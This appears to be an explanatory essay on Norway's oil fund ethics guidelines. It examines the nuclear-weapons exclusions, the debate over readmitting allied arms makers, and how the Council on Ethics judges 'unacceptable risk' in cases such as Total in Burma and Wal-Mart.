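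In 2021 politicians extended the rule to delivery systems, but only those with no other use. It therefore covers submarines built to launch nuclear missiles and not fighter aircraft that can drop either nuclear or ordinary bombs. In September 2024 Norges Bank excluded General Dynamics and the Indian conglomerate Larsen & Toubro for their roles in building such submarines. IPE reported that the bank's stated reason was the "production of key components to nuclear weapons", so the fund can treat a whole submarine as a component.

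A company can face exclusion because of a business it buys. GenCorp, which made engines for the American Minuteman and Trident missiles, had been on the fund's exclusion list since 2007. It later became Aerojet Rocketdyne, which L3Harris bought. The Council then recommended excluding L3Harris, citing Aerojet Rocketdyne's work on Trident and on the Sentinel, a new American intercontinental missile, according to Don't Bank on the Bomb's *Norway's Government Pension Fund divests from L3Harris Technologies*.

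Companies also leave the exclusion list, and occasionally return. The Council on Ethics' *Nuclear Weapons*, an index of its recommendations, includes revocations for BAE Systems in 2012, AECOM in 2020 and Serco in 2023. BAE was excluded again in 2018 because it had agreed in 2015 to maintain and modernise Trident and Minuteman III missiles.

### The fourteen excluded companies

In December 2024, Norges Bank listed fourteen companies as excluded over nuclear weapons, and ICAN's submission of September 2026 lists the same ones. Ten are American. The dates below are for the nuclear decisions, because the fund had already excluded some of the companies over cluster munitions.

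| Company | Country | Nuclear weapons work | Decision published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airbus | Netherlands | ASMP-A and M51 missiles for France | 2006 |
| BAE Systems | United Kingdom | Upkeep of American Trident and Minuteman III missiles | 2018 |
| Boeing | United States | Minuteman III guidance, and communications between silos and command centres | 2006 |
| BWX Technologies | United States | Highly enriched uranium | 2013 |
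| Fluor | United States | Tritium for warheads | 2018 |
| General Dynamics | United States | Submarines that launch nuclear missiles | 2024 |
| Honeywell | United States | Tritium for warheads, and earlier work on weapons testing | 2006 |
| Huntington Ingalls | United States | Tritium for warheads | 2018 |
| Jacobs Solutions | United States | One-third share in the operator of Britain's warhead establishment | 2013 |
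| L3Harris | United States | Rocket motors for nuclear missiles | 2024 |
| Larsen & Toubro | India | Submarines for India's nuclear forces | 2024 |
| Lockheed Martin | United States | Trident missiles and Minuteman III re-entry systems | 2013 |
| Northrop Grumman | United States | Development, production and maintenance of nuclear weapon systems | 2006 |
| Safran | France | M51 missile for the French navy | 2006 |

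Some of these grounds may be out of date. Jacobs spun off much of its government services work in 2024 and combined it with another company, Amentum, which now helps run an American nuclear weapons laboratory. Amentum may today meet the criterion instead of Jacobs.

Together the excluded companies were worth about 1 trillion dollars in November 2025, according to a Reuters count that Investor.bg reported. The figure is approximate because the count included the French company Thales, which was not on the official list, and left out Honeywell, which was. The fund owns on average 1.5 percent of the world's listed companies, according to Boursorama's *Sécurité de la Norvège*. If it held that share of all fourteen, its holdings would be worth about 15 billion dollars, less than 1 percent of the fund, so the dispute is about much more than lost returns.

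Campaigners think the list is too short. Don't Bank on the Bomb found in 2023 that the fund still had substantial holdings in other companies involved in producing nuclear weapons. *Atomvåpen og de etiske retningslinjene for investeringer i oljefondet* (2025), by ICAN's Norwegian branch, names seven such companies in the fund's portfolio on 1 January 2025: Babcock, Bharat Dynamics, Leidos, Leonardo, Rolls-Royce, RTX (formerly Raytheon) and Thales. The holdings it lists total about 43 billion kroner, including 34.6 billion in RTX and Rolls-Royce.

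Whether the fund has been inconsistent depends on what counts as nuclear weapons work. ICAN counts work on warheads and on delivery systems specifically designed to carry them. It includes technology that also has civilian uses, but not technology that could merely be adapted for nuclear war. The fund's own approach is similar, yet some of the results are hard to reconcile. The fund excludes Boeing partly for communications equipment that links missile silos to their commanders, but it held RTX, which ICAN's Norwegian branch says makes communications systems for nuclear warfare. It excludes General Dynamics for building submarines, but it held Rolls-Royce, which helps make the propulsion for Britain's new ones. The Council may have considered RTX's and Rolls-Royce's contributions less central, or it may not have examined them closely yet.

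The kroner figures give the value of the fund's entire stake in each company, which is much more than the amount tied to nuclear weapons. Rolls-Royce's largest business is airliner engines, for example, so most of the 15.2 billion kroner in its shares has nothing to do with submarines.

### Does "normal use" cover a weapon meant never to be used?

The "normal use" test fits cluster munitions well because armies fire them, but it fits nuclear weapons less well. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and the governments that own them say their purpose is to prevent war. If deterrence is the normal use of a nuclear missile, then its normal use does not kill anyone.

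The most natural reply is that "use" means detonation. On this reading, the test concerns what would happen if somebody fired the weapon as its designers intended, regardless of how likely that is. ICAN argues that the result would always violate the laws of war, because nuclear weapons cannot be directed at a specific military objective and cause harm that lasts for generations. This is hard to defend for every case, since a small nuclear weapon used against warships in mid-ocean might kill few civilians. But most of the fourteen companies work on long-range missiles, warheads or submarines for strategic arsenals, and a lawful way of using these near a city is very hard to imagine.

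International law supports a slightly weaker claim. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that using nuclear weapons would generally be contrary to the laws of war, as 21 Norwegian organisations pointed out to the committee in *Innspill fra norske sivilsamfunnsorganisasjoner til Gjedrem-utvalgets gjennomgang av det etiske rammeverket* (2025). But in the same opinion, the judges could not decide whether use would be unlawful in an extreme case of self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake, which is the case that deterrence is about.

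One could also argue that the threat itself is wrong. Deterrence works only if the other side believes the threat is real, so it requires what ICAN calls a "readiness to commit mass slaughter". If an act would be a crime, it seems wrong to stand ready to commit it. Defenders of deterrence answer that a government makes the threat so that it will never have to act on it, and that forming a conditional intention is better than allowing a war that the intention would have prevented. Whichever side is right, it is a government that makes the threat. A company that makes rocket motors does not decide when to launch them, so this argument applies to the company only indirectly.

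The risk of catastrophe is easier to connect to the companies, because the risk would not exist without the weapons they build. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of nuclear war is one in a thousand each year. Over a century, the chance would be 1 − 0.999^100, or nearly 10 percent. If the annual chance were one in a hundred, the chance over a century would be about 63 percent. A risk that looks negligible in any one year can therefore be large over the lifetime of a fund Norway keeps for future generations. ICAN's Norwegian branch says that an accident, a misunderstanding or a human error could start a nuclear war.

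But a defender of deterrence can accept all of this and ask how likely a major war would be without nuclear weapons. If a nuclear war would kill twenty times as many people as a conventional one, the deterrent reduces expected deaths only if it makes major war more than twenty times less likely. Nobody knows either number with confidence. Eighty years without a nuclear attack is some evidence that the annual risk is not very high, but even with an annual risk of one in a hundred, the chance of seeing no attack in eighty years would be almost half.

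The Council doesn't have to estimate these probabilities under the product criterion. The criterion lists nuclear weapons by name, and the most natural reading of the "normal use" test is about how severe a weapon's effects are when it is detonated. Because the deterrence argument is about how rarely that happens, it gives a government a reason to change the rule but doesn't give the Council a reason to interpret the existing rule differently.

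### The consistency argument

Jens Stoltenberg, the finance minister, rests his case mainly on Norway's own behaviour. He calls it a paradox that a NATO member's fund cannot invest in the companies that make NATO's nuclear deterrent credible, Norway's News in English's *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (2026) reported. The full argument goes roughly like this:

1. Norway relies on NATO's nuclear deterrent for its security.
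2. Norway buys conventional arms from companies that help to build that deterrent.
3. If it is acceptable to rely on a weapon and to do business with its makers, it is acceptable to own shares in them.
4. The fund may therefore own shares in them.

The first premise fairly describes NATO's policy. ICAN disputes that the policy makes anyone safer, arguing that nuclear threats and arms build-ups make conflict more likely. Its Norwegian branch also doubts that nuclear protection is credible, since France would have to risk Paris to defend Oslo. These are serious objections to the alliance's strategy, but they don't affect an argument about consistency, which requires only that Norway has chosen to rely on that strategy, as it has.

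Norway also buys weapons from companies that the fund excludes. The ministry cites fighter jets from Lockheed Martin and frigates from BAE Systems. Stoltenberg told the Storting in October 2025 that Norway considers it ethical to pay such companies large sums but unethical to receive much smaller sums from them as returns. Knut Kjær, who ran the fund from its start until 2007, sees no reason to avoid shares in companies whose products Norway buys anyway.

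Most of the disagreement is over the third premise. ICAN replies that a buyer pays for particular goods, while an owner has an economic interest in everything the company does. Norway gets a frigate from BAE, whereas a shareholder gets a share of all BAE's earnings, including those from maintaining Trident missiles. The 21 organisations draw the same distinction, describing a purchase as a single transaction that does not carry an owner's responsibility for the company's business as a whole.

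How strong this reply is depends on what one thinks is wrong with owning the shares. If the wrong is helping the company, Stoltenberg has the stronger argument, because a government that orders frigates pays BAE directly, while an investor who buys existing shares on a stock exchange usually gives it no money. But the Graver committee was concerned with taking a share of the profit from a wrong. On that view, it matters that missiles pay for part of the dividend but not for the frigate. The reply seems to defeat only the argument from purchases, though, not the argument from reliance.

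Norway is protected by the nuclear weapons themselves, a kind of benefit that buying frigates does not involve. The best answer to this objection is that Norway has few alternatives to NATO's protection, while the fund can buy thousands of stocks other than Lockheed Martin. A country can accept something terrible because it sees no other way to be safe, and still decline to make money from it. Norway treats tobacco similarly. The state allows and taxes cigarette sales, but the fund may not own the manufacturers. The Gjedrem committee would keep the tobacco ban, so it evidently accepts that the fund can refuse to own companies whose products Norway permits.

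Stoltenberg could answer that Norway tolerates tobacco as a vice but supports deterrence as a policy. This difference seems to matter most. Someone who thinks the deterrent is right, and that building it is necessary work, has no reason to feel uneasy about the dividends, but someone who sees it as a grim necessity, to be got rid of as soon as possible, has a reason not to invest. An appeal to consistency can't settle the disagreement, because Norway would be just as consistent if it stopped relying on nuclear weapons, as a critic of them could ask it to do. Norway's membership of the alliance doesn't establish that relying on them is right.

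Supporters of a change also make the more practical argument that a strong defence industry is now crucial to Norway's security, as Henrik Asheim, deputy leader of the Conservatives, says in Teknisk Ukeblad's *Sterke reaksjoner på foreslåtte etiske endringer i oljefondet* (2026). ICAN's Norwegian branch replies that orders determine how many weapons a company makes, that the companies do not lack capital, and that trading in their shares does not necessarily give them any more. It adds that ten of the fourteen companies are American, so buying their shares would be an odd way to build up European industry. This reply is strong, but it also weakens ICAN's own claim that investment contributes to production, because if buying shares does little to increase the production of frigates, it does little to increase the production of warheads.

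### What message would the fund send?

Apart from the profit itself, the remaining issue is the message that investing would send. Grete Herlofson, secretary general of the Norwegian Red Cross, says that investing in nuclear weapons would signal to the whole world that they are acceptable, and she calls this signal deadly. The 21 organisations similarly argue that owning shares lends a company legitimacy and weakens the norm against the weapons.

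Some evidence suggests that other investors pay attention to the fund's exclusions. Funds connected with Equinor, the Norwegian state-controlled energy company, have an exclusion list that bars Airbus and other nuclear weapons producers, with the reason listed as "NBIM exclusion list" (NBIM is the part of Norges Bank that runs the oil fund). UA.News' *Norwegian committee urges fund to invest in nuclear weapons makers* reports that Lawrence Loh, an analyst who spoke to Al Jazeera, thinks a softer Norwegian line could affect investors elsewhere.

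The effect is probably strongest among Norwegian investors. In much of Europe the norm was weaker to begin with, since the EU's definition of controversial weapons leaves out nuclear weapons. The effect on the governments that order the weapons is less direct, and no nuclear-armed state is likely to give up a missile because a pension fund excludes its manufacturer. But readmitting the companies after twenty years would be more noticeable than never having excluded them, and governments could cite the readmission to defend their arsenals.

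### The committee's exception

The Gjedrem committee proposes to keep the ban on nuclear weapons producers but exempt companies based in states that are allied with Norway and recognised as nuclear-weapon states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. According to Teknisk Ukeblad, the committee argues that NATO's nuclear umbrella has become more important as the security situation has worsened, and that these companies produce weapons Norway needs for its own protection. The recommendations were unanimous, and the bans on other weapons would not change.

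The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states. Norway is allied with the United States, the United Kingdom and France, but not with Russia or China. The exception would therefore readmit the ten American companies, BAE Systems and Safran. Larsen & Toubro would remain excluded, because India is neither an ally nor a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty.

Airbus is the difficult case because ICAN lists it as a Dutch company that is also registered in France, Germany and Spain. The Netherlands is an ally but not a nuclear-weapon state, so on a literal reading Airbus would remain excluded for its work on French missiles, while Safran would be allowed back even though it works on one of the same missiles. According to the Bulgarian site Actualno, however, the *Financial Times* counted thirteen companies that could return, including Airbus and leaving out only Larsen & Toubro. Both counts can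 be defended, depending on whether a company's home is where it has its legal seat or where it does most of its business.

The exception produces odd results beyond Airbus because it depends on where a company is based, not on whose weapons it builds. An Italian or German firm that made a small part for a French missile would be barred, while the fund could still invest in the main French contractor. The exception also depends on the alliance lasting. If the United States left NATO, as President Trump has at times threatened to do, the fund might have to sell its shares in ten large American companies during a serious diplomatic crisis for Norway.

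ICAN's main objection is that a warhead built for an ally is no less destructive or indiscriminate than any other, and the weapons rule is supposed to be about the weapon. ICAN's Norwegian branch adds that allied governments change, and that a careful French president may have a reckless successor. The committee could reply that the chance of a weapon being used depends heavily on who holds it. That is a reasonable claim about risk, but relying on it would replace a test of what the product does with a judgement about which governments to trust. The product criteria were attractive largely because they required no such judgements.

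Svein Gjedrem, the committee's chairman, insists that the fund is not a tool for influencing the world. His committee's second reason, that Norway needs certain weapons, fits awkwardly with this because it is about defence policy. The 21 organisations warn that if the fund adapts its ethics to the defence industry, the Storting may start to direct its investments towards other favoured industries. Hans Andreas Limi of the right-wing Progress Party also says the fund should not be an instrument of foreign policy, but concludes from this that it should be allowed to buy the shares.

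### Two treaties

The committee's exception uses the Non-Proliferation Treaty for a purpose it was not designed for. The treaty, in force since 1970, is a bargain in which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and all parties promise to pursue negotiations on disarmament. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1967. This definition reflects which states already had the weapons when governments drafted the treaty, and is not a judgment about whether those states deserve them. Norway is one of 191 parties.

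ICAN argues that a country that has promised to work towards a world without nuclear weapons should not profit from making new ones. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which contains that promise, does not mention investors, and the five recognised nuclear states have kept modernising their arsenals for decades while remaining members. The treaty therefore does not forbid the fund to own shares in Lockheed Martin, but it gives no real support for owning them either, because it tolerates the five arsenals on the understanding that their owners will negotiate them away.

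The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons is much closer to the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions. States adopted it in 2017, and it came into force in January 2021. It bans the weapons for all its members and prohibits threatening to use them as well as using them. It also contains the same ban on assistance that some lawyers think rules out investment in the makers of cluster munitions. Neither Norway nor any other NATO country has joined, because membership would be hard to reconcile with relying on a nuclear threat.

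ICAN's Norwegian branch asks whether the parties that want a change think nuclear weapons violate humanitarian principles less than cluster munitions do. That would be hard to argue, given the size of nuclear explosions. The parties can point to the main legal difference in Norway's case, which is that Norway has promised other states to have nothing to do with cluster munitions and has made no such promise about nuclear weapons. But the fund began excluding makers of cluster munitions before any treaty banned those weapons, so it did not need a legal duty to exclude a company.

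### The politics of a change

The Norwegian debate on this question has moved quickly. In April 2025 the government proposed no change to the ban, according to Cyprus Mail's *Norway's wealth fund will remain calm despite losses, government says* (2025). In June the Storting voted overwhelmingly against a proposal to lift it. By late October Stoltenberg was making the consistency argument in parliament, and two weeks later the government asked the Gjedrem committee to examine it.

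The proposals divided Norway's parties in October 2026. Oda Indgaard of the Greens called them completely crazy and an ethical collapse. Kirsti Bergstø, leader of the Socialist Left Party, said the world needs more nuclear disarmament, and the Reds were also strongly critical. The Liberals called the nuclear proposal "enormously problematic", according to Norway's News in English. The Conservatives thought the report was a good starting point, and the Progress Party welcomed it.

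Labour, which governs without a majority, is divided. Raymond Johansen, a former mayor of Oslo and party secretary, said anyone who sees nuclear weapons as an investment opportunity has not understood the risk they pose. Fawzi Warsame, who leads the party's youth organisation, objected to earning money "at the risk of wiping out humanity". Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre said the government would form its opinion after the public consultation.

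A change would probably have enough votes, since the Progress Party and the Conservatives, the second- and third-largest parties, both favour letting the fund invest. But Labour also needs the Greens and the Socialist Left to pass its budget, and the Socialist Left has used that leverage over the fund before.

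## What "unacceptable risk" means

The Council on Ethics has to find out what a company makes to apply the weapons rule, but the conduct criteria require it to predict what a company will do and judge whether the risk is too great for the fund to remain an owner. The guidelines call such a risk "unacceptable" but do not define the word. Its meaning comes from the committee reports behind the guidelines and from the cases the Council has decided since 2005.

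### A rule about the future

The Graver committee decided against using the fund to punish companies because it thought that penalising and rewarding them went beyond the fund's obligations. Its reasoning appears in the Norwegian government's *The Petroleum Fund*, an English version of part of the committee's report. The committee thought the fund should withdraw from a company only to avoid complicity in future unethical actions. Selling shares cannot undo the fund's part in what the company has already done.

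The committee explained complicity with the example of someone who holds a door open for a bank robber. That person is an accomplice even if the robber could easily have got out without help. Benefiting from a wrong is not enough to make someone complicit, so the robber's children are not accomplices even though the robberies pay for their upbringing. An investor is closer to the person at the door, because the investor chooses the company freely and for profit. But the committee did not think an investor could be complicit in actions that nobody could have anticipated, or in circumstances the company had no significant control over.

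In the University of Bergen working paper *Fra ekspertetikk til folkemoral*, Tjøtta (2026) calls the comparison misleading because the robbery has already happened, whereas the company's wrongdoing is only expected. The analogy still works if the robber is on his way in. Someone who holds the door for a masked man does not know that he will rob the bank, but has good reason to expect it. The analogy does not show how confident the person at the door has to be.

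The committee wrote of a company that "can be expected to commit grossly unethical actions", which suggests that wrongdoing should be more likely than not. The version of the guidelines that the Norwegian government (2004) issued that November refers instead to risk. In an early English translation, the opening principle mentions an "unacceptable risk" and the exclusion clause a "considerable risk". When the Council quoted the exclusion clause in English a year later, it wrote "unacceptable risk" there too. The difference may only reflect translators' choices, but it affects the meaning, because a considerable risk is a large one, while even a small risk can be unacceptable if the possible harm is terrible.

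A change in wording also shifted the test from the fund's contribution to the company's. In 2005 the Council had to decide whether the fund itself risked contributing to human rights violations by owning a company. In a later version, which Abolition Forum's *The implications of the ethical guidelines for the Norwegian Petroleum Fund* reproduces, the risk is that "the company contributes to or is responsible for" them. This simplified the Council's work, because under the old wording it had to connect the fund to the company and the company to the abuse, and to explain how a company could violate human rights at all, since in law those rights bind states. The newer wording concerns only the company, and "responsible for" plainly covers one that mistreats its own workers.

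### Why a risk is enough

The Council on Ethics' *Recommendation of 14 November 2005* (2005), which concerned the French oil company Total, states that the Council need not prove that a company will contribute to abuse, because an unacceptable risk is sufficient. One reason for this standard is that nobody can prove what a company will do next year. Even proof about the past can be impossible to get. Burmese citizens sued Unocal, Total's American partner, over abuses along a gas pipeline the two companies were building. A court of appeals found enough evidence to let the case go ahead, but the parties settled in March 2005, so no court ruled on the facts.

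The Council also lacks a court's power to search an office or compel anyone to testify, and some of its early sources did not want it to publish their information. It can more easily justify acting on weaker evidence because an excluded company loses only one shareholder and never had a right to the fund's money, though a public accusation from a respected body can hurt the company more than the sale of the shares does. Nagell, in *Investor responsibility and Norway's Government Pension Fund*, describes the investor's duty as taking steps to reduce the risk of contributing to harm, which an investor can do without being certain.

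A rule that requires only a risk could exclude almost any large company, since all of them carry some risk of serious wrongdoing. The Graver committee therefore wanted "fairly restrictive criteria" and thought only the most serious violations should lead to exclusion. The Council concluded from this that whether a risk is unacceptable depends partly on how serious the act would be.

### What Norges Bank weighs

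The Norwegian government's *Guidelines for Observation and Exclusion of companies from the Government Pension Fund* (2022) listed factors that Norges Bank could consider before excluding a company for its conduct:

- the probability of future violations
- their severity and extent
- the connection between the violations and the company
- whether the company is doing what can be expected to reduce the risk within a reasonable time

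The bank has no formula for estimating probability. Severity and extent can partly make up for each other, because the human rights criterion covers violations that are "serious or systematic". In the Total case, the Council thought that a small number of violations could be enough for exclusion if they were very serious, and that less serious ones could be enough if a company committed them systematically. A few killings might therefore justify exclusion, as might a policy of cheating thousands of workers out of their wages.

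The connection between a company and a violation matters most when someone else commits the violation. The Mestad committee, which reviewed the guidelines in 2020, wanted the Council on Ethics to consider how serious the violation was and how closely the company was involved. A company can be close enough if it causes, facilitates or encourages a business partner's violation. The committee thought the connection could be somewhat looser for particularly serious and foreseeable violations. The Council still relies on this passage from the committee's review, which matters a great deal for companies whose customers do the harm.

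Prevention overlaps with probability, since a company that inspects its factories properly is less likely to have abuses in them. Listing prevention separately is still useful because the bank can see what a company is doing now but can only guess at a probability. The bank could judge these efforts by looking at the company's management, its environmental and social policies, and whether it helps to put things right for people it has harmed. That last factor is relevant to future risk, not only to punishment, because a company that compensates its victims gives some evidence that it accepts the norm it broke.

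Missing information can also help make a risk unacceptable, according to the Mestad committee's report, when the risk of gross violations is already high enough, especially if the company won't explain itself. The committee limited this to special situations. It did not want the Council to exclude a whole sector or type of company on these grounds, and the Council still had to assess each company individually.

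The guidelines set no weights for these factors, which the bank "may" consider along with others. The bank also had to consider whether it could reduce the risk by using its rights as an owner.

### Total in Burma

In 2005 the Council had to decide two cases involving large companies with terrible reputations, and it came to opposite conclusions. It applied the same four-part test in both:

- There must be some kind of link between the company's operations and the violations, and the fund must be able to see it.
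- The violations must have served the company's interests or made conditions easier for it.
- The company must have contributed actively to the violations, or known of them without trying to prevent them.
- The violations must be going on now, or there must be an unacceptable risk that they will happen in the future.

The finance ministry asked the Council about Total in April 2005. The fund owned 0.67 percent of the company, a stake worth 5.7 billion kroner at the end of 2004. Total held the largest stake in a project that produced gas off the coast of Burma, then under military rule, and piped it to Thailand. The pipeline crossed 63 kilometres of Burmese land, and soldiers secured the route during construction from 1995 to 1998. Human rights groups accused the soldiers of driving villagers from their homes and forcing local people to build camps, roads and helicopter pads. Total denied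 hiring the soldiers and said it had compensated people when it learned of forced labour.

The Council mostly believed the accusations. It thought Total had probably known about the abuses during construction and had done little to stop them. Because exclusion is not a punishment for past conduct, the Council had to ask whether Total would do the same again, and it thought this unlikely. The company had begun to investigate incidents along the pipeline and take complaints to the energy ministry, and local people told visiting researchers that the army was more disciplined there than elsewhere. The Council also reasoned that the bad publicity had harmed Total far more than forced labour could have benefited it.

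The Council knew this prediction was open to doubt. It acknowledged that good standards are easier to keep once construction is over and only maintenance remains. Total's improvement was therefore weak evidence of how it would behave on its next construction site, and to predict that, the Council had to rely on its view of the company's incentives.

Total's critics also argued that it was supporting the regime simply by doing business in Burma. Estimates of the authorities' earnings from the gas field ranged from $200 million to $450 million a year. The Council replied that presence and tax payments alone could not justify exclusion, because it would then have to judge which governments were bad enough, which the guidelines did not require. It expected the regime's forced labour and persecution to continue, and it thought the soldiers who guarded the pipeline very probably committed abuses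 elsewhere. But it found no direct link between these abuses and Total's current operations, and no sign that the soldiers committed them for Total's benefit.

In this case the future violations were close to certain and extremely serious, but the Council did not recommend exclusion because the company's connection to them was too weak. Even a high risk of severe violations is therefore not enough for exclusion unless the company contributes to that risk.

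Campaigners disputed the facts more than the test. EarthRights International accused Total of misleading investors and the public about conditions in Burma, according to Human Rights House's *Petroleum producers in Burma change practice or withdraw*, and the Norwegian Burma Committee said that forced labour, killings and rape were still widespread where Total operated. Total denied the allegations. If the campaigners were right, the Council's test would have pointed towards excluding Total, at least if the abuses served the company and it did not try to stop them.

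### Wal-Mart

The Council on Ethics' *Recommendation of 15 November 2005* advised excluding the American retailer Wal-Mart and its Mexican subsidiary. The same five members had made the Total decision a day earlier. Much of the evidence came from Wal-Mart itself, which had inspected 5,300 suppliers and reported that 46 percent did not pay the minimum wage and benefits, 35 percent had no fire protection and 31 percent kept no documents showing their workers' ages. Wal-Mart's own employees did 85 percent of the inspections, and in 2004 only 8 percent were unannounced, so a factory usually had time to send children home and coach the adults. In the United States, the company faced lawsuits over unpaid overtime and lower pay for women, and it stopped its workers from forming unions.

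The Council found that Wal-Mart met all four parts of its test, without trying to prove every allegation. Wal-Mart ran the American shops itself and bought the suppliers' goods. The violations kept its costs down. It was directly responsible for what happened in its own operations, and the Council assumed that it largely knew about conditions at its suppliers and largely refrained from trying to improve them.

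The case depended mostly on whether more incidents were likely, so isolated ones, even if serious, would probably not have been enough. But the Council found a pattern, and nothing suggested that Wal-Mart planned to change it. Investors had asked the company to try independent inspections in 2001, and it concluded that its own system was sufficient. They raised the matter again at its general meeting in 2003. The Council wrote to the company in September 2005 to ask about the allegations and received no reply.

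The severity of their conduct was therefore not the main difference between the two companies. Forced labour under an army is worse than most of what the Council described at Wal-Mart. Both companies had also received years of bad publicity. The Council thought this would restrain Total, but it had evidence that publicity had not restrained Wal-Mart. The two predictions are therefore consistent, though the Council never compared them directly.

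The Norwegian Ministry of Finance announced Wal-Mart's exclusion in *Two companies* (June 2006), and the fund sold a holding worth about 2.5 billion kroner, according to IPE.

Thirteen years later, the Council on Ethics' *Tilrådning om å oppheve utelukkelsen av Walmart Inc og Wal-Mart de Mexico* (2019) advised ending Walmart's exclusion from the fund. The company had used outside auditors since 2009, and in 2018 it reviewed 13,000 audit reports and carried out about 500 investigations. The Council found fewer reports of poor conditions at its suppliers and no longer saw grounds to say that Walmart systematically discriminated or made people work without pay. Walmart looked no worse than other large companies in three years of news reports.

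In 2019, Walmart still worked against unions in the United States, and the Council still thought it deserved criticism for this. But the Council had recommended exclusion in 2005 because of all the violations taken together, and had said that opposition to unions would probably not be enough by itself. It kept to that view in 2019. Readmission means only that the remaining risk is below the threshold, not that the company respects everyone's rights. The comparison with other large companies also suggests that whether a risk is acceptable depends partly on how common it is, which offers little reassurance if a whole industry treats its workers badly.

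### Courts, precaution and expected harm

In a Norwegian criminal trial, the prosecution has to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the accused committed a past act. The Council needs much less evidence of wrongdoing, but it also needs a reason to think the wrongdoing will continue. A company with a criminal conviction can therefore stay in the fund, and one that has never been charged can be excluded.

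Civil courts usually require less proof than criminal ones. A claimant typically has to show that the defendant more likely than not caused a loss, and the court then awards compensation. The fund's standard is quite different. In 2005 the Council assumed that Total knew as much about the abuses as Unocal, which had just paid to settle a civil claim over them, but still recommended that the fund keep its Total shares. Walmart settled 63 lawsuits over unpaid work in 2008 for between 350 and 640 million dollars, but it remained excluded for another eleven years. The Mestad committee also separated the fund's standard from legal liability, explaining that a company can "contribute" to a violation without being legally complicit in it.

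The precautionary principle is closer to the fund's standard. It holds that serious or irreversible damage should be prevented without waiting for scientific certainty. The Council uses it in environmental cases, especially for large projects in tropical rainforest, which scientists doubt can be restored once cleared. If the forest is valuable enough and the damage would last, the Council may find an unacceptable risk even if the authorities have approved the project. But the Council does not apply the principle as a general rule. In the Total case, the Council found it difficult to say anything certain about the company's future conduct, and the company stayed in the fund.

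Another approach is to calculate expected harm by multiplying the probability of an event by the number of people it would hurt. This could be used to compare two hypothetical companies whose harm would clearly count as a serious violation under the guidelines if it happened.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of causing harm | 60% | 1% |
| People harmed if it happens | 10 | 100,000 |
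| Expected victims | 6 | 1,000 |
| More likely than not to cause harm? | Yes | No |

A "more likely than not" test would exclude only company A, but a test of expected harm would rank company B far higher, because its expected number of victims is about 167 times company A's. A fund that could exclude only one of the companies would therefore have to choose between the tests.

The guidelines do not settle this, because they list probability, severity and extent but do not specify how much of one makes up for a lack of another. The texts behind them can support either answer. The Graver committee wrote about companies that "can be expected" to do wrong, and nobody expects an event with a 1 percent chance. But the Council made whether a risk is unacceptable depend on how serious the act is, which favours excluding B. The same uncertainty would affect any company whose worst outcome is unlikely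 but enormous, as critics say of frontier AI developers.

There is a good case for taking B more seriously than the "more likely than not" test allows. The fund owns thousands of companies. If a hundred of them resembled B, the fund should expect about one disaster with 100,000 victims, even though applying the test to each company would never have revealed a problem. The ranking does not depend on a precise estimate of B's probability. At 0.1 percent, B would still have 100 expected victims.

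But a fund would struggle to rely on expected harm alone, because nobody can estimate a 1 percent chance of an event that has never happened as reliably as a 60 percent chance of one that happens most years. A critic could imagine a huge disaster for almost any chemical maker or airline, give it a small probability and demand exclusion. The fund would probably need some evidence that the company's conduct could really lead to the harm before it based a decision on the number of victims. The company's precautions would then matter a good deal. If B could reduce its risk to 0.01 percent at a reasonable cost and refused, its refusal would be a stronger reason to exclude it than the original estimate. The guidelines allow this reasoning but do not require it.

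### Is the standard too vague?

A critic could say that the Council has never really explained its threshold. The four-part test does not help much, because its last part itself uses the words "unacceptable risk". The test specifies the kind of risk, but not how large it can be before it becomes unacceptable.

Tjøtta thinks the problem is the fund's method itself. He classes it as casuistry, which means judging a new case by comparing it with an accepted one. Blaise Pascal mocked seventeenth-century Jesuits for using casuistry to excuse almost anything, and Tjøtta thinks the fund's experts can use it to justify almost any exclusion. In his main example, Caterpillar, the Council accepted that the company sold ordinary bulldozers but held it responsible because it knew where they were going. Tjøtta expects the same argument to be applied to the large technology companies.

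If the reasoning about Caterpillar leads predictably to Microsoft, it has definite content, so that example doesn't seem to show that the standard is vague. One can still object that the reasoning excludes too much. Courts also work with undefined terms such as "reasonable care", which become clearer as judges decide cases and give reasons. The Council does something similar. In the Wal-Mart case it quoted its Total recommendation at length and applied the same test point by point, and in 2019 it held itself to what it had written in 2005.

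Published reasons also let people dispute specific parts of a decision. In a later case, the ministry rejected the Council's view of the relationship between PetroChina and its parent company CNPC. It did not question the Council's findings on how pipeline companies contributed to abuses in Burma, so EarthRights International could point this out and use those findings against other companies.

The Council's practice has not been entirely consistent. In the Total recommendation it wrote that the four criteria "must be met". A day later, in the Wal-Mart recommendation, it described them as parts of an overall assessment and said that a company need not meet all four. This made no difference to Wal-Mart, which met them all, but it could matter to a company that met only three. The Council later seems to have settled on a shorter version. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Council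 on Ethics' assessment of companies with operations in Burma* summarises a letter that gives two basic conditions: a connection between the company's operations and the violations, and an unacceptable risk of contributing to future ones.

Some critics believed that the Council was treating similar companies differently. Burma News International's *Report condemns Norway fund's Burma investments* quotes one who said that Norway was afraid to single out Total because the French government supported the company. In its Wal-Mart recommendation, the Council accused the world's largest retailer of serious abuses, which is some evidence against timidity but does not show what the Council would have done about a large French company with a weaker defence.

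The Council applied the same principle in later pipeline cases. According to BankTrack, it told the ministry in 2007 that an agreement to build a new pipeline in Burma would by itself be grounds for exclusion. This followed from the Total case, where the abuses had happened during construction. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Recommendations from 2011, 2012 and 2013 concerning the companies POSCO, Daewoo International* records that the Council recommended excluding several companies in 2011 over an 800-kilometre pipeline across the country, then withdrew the advice in September 2013 because construction had finished that June. The awkward result is that a company can stop being an unacceptable risk simply because the dangerous work is over.

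EarthRights International counted at least seven companies in the fund's portfolio that were involved in building new pipelines in Burma, and criticised the Council for doing nothing about them. The Council has since argued that not every problem in the portfolio should lead to a reaction from the fund, and that it needs room to set priorities and use its judgement. That is realistic, but it means the fund may keep one company and exclude another that is no worse, because the Council investigated only the second. Publishing its reasons doesn't solve this, since the Council publishes none for companies it never examines.

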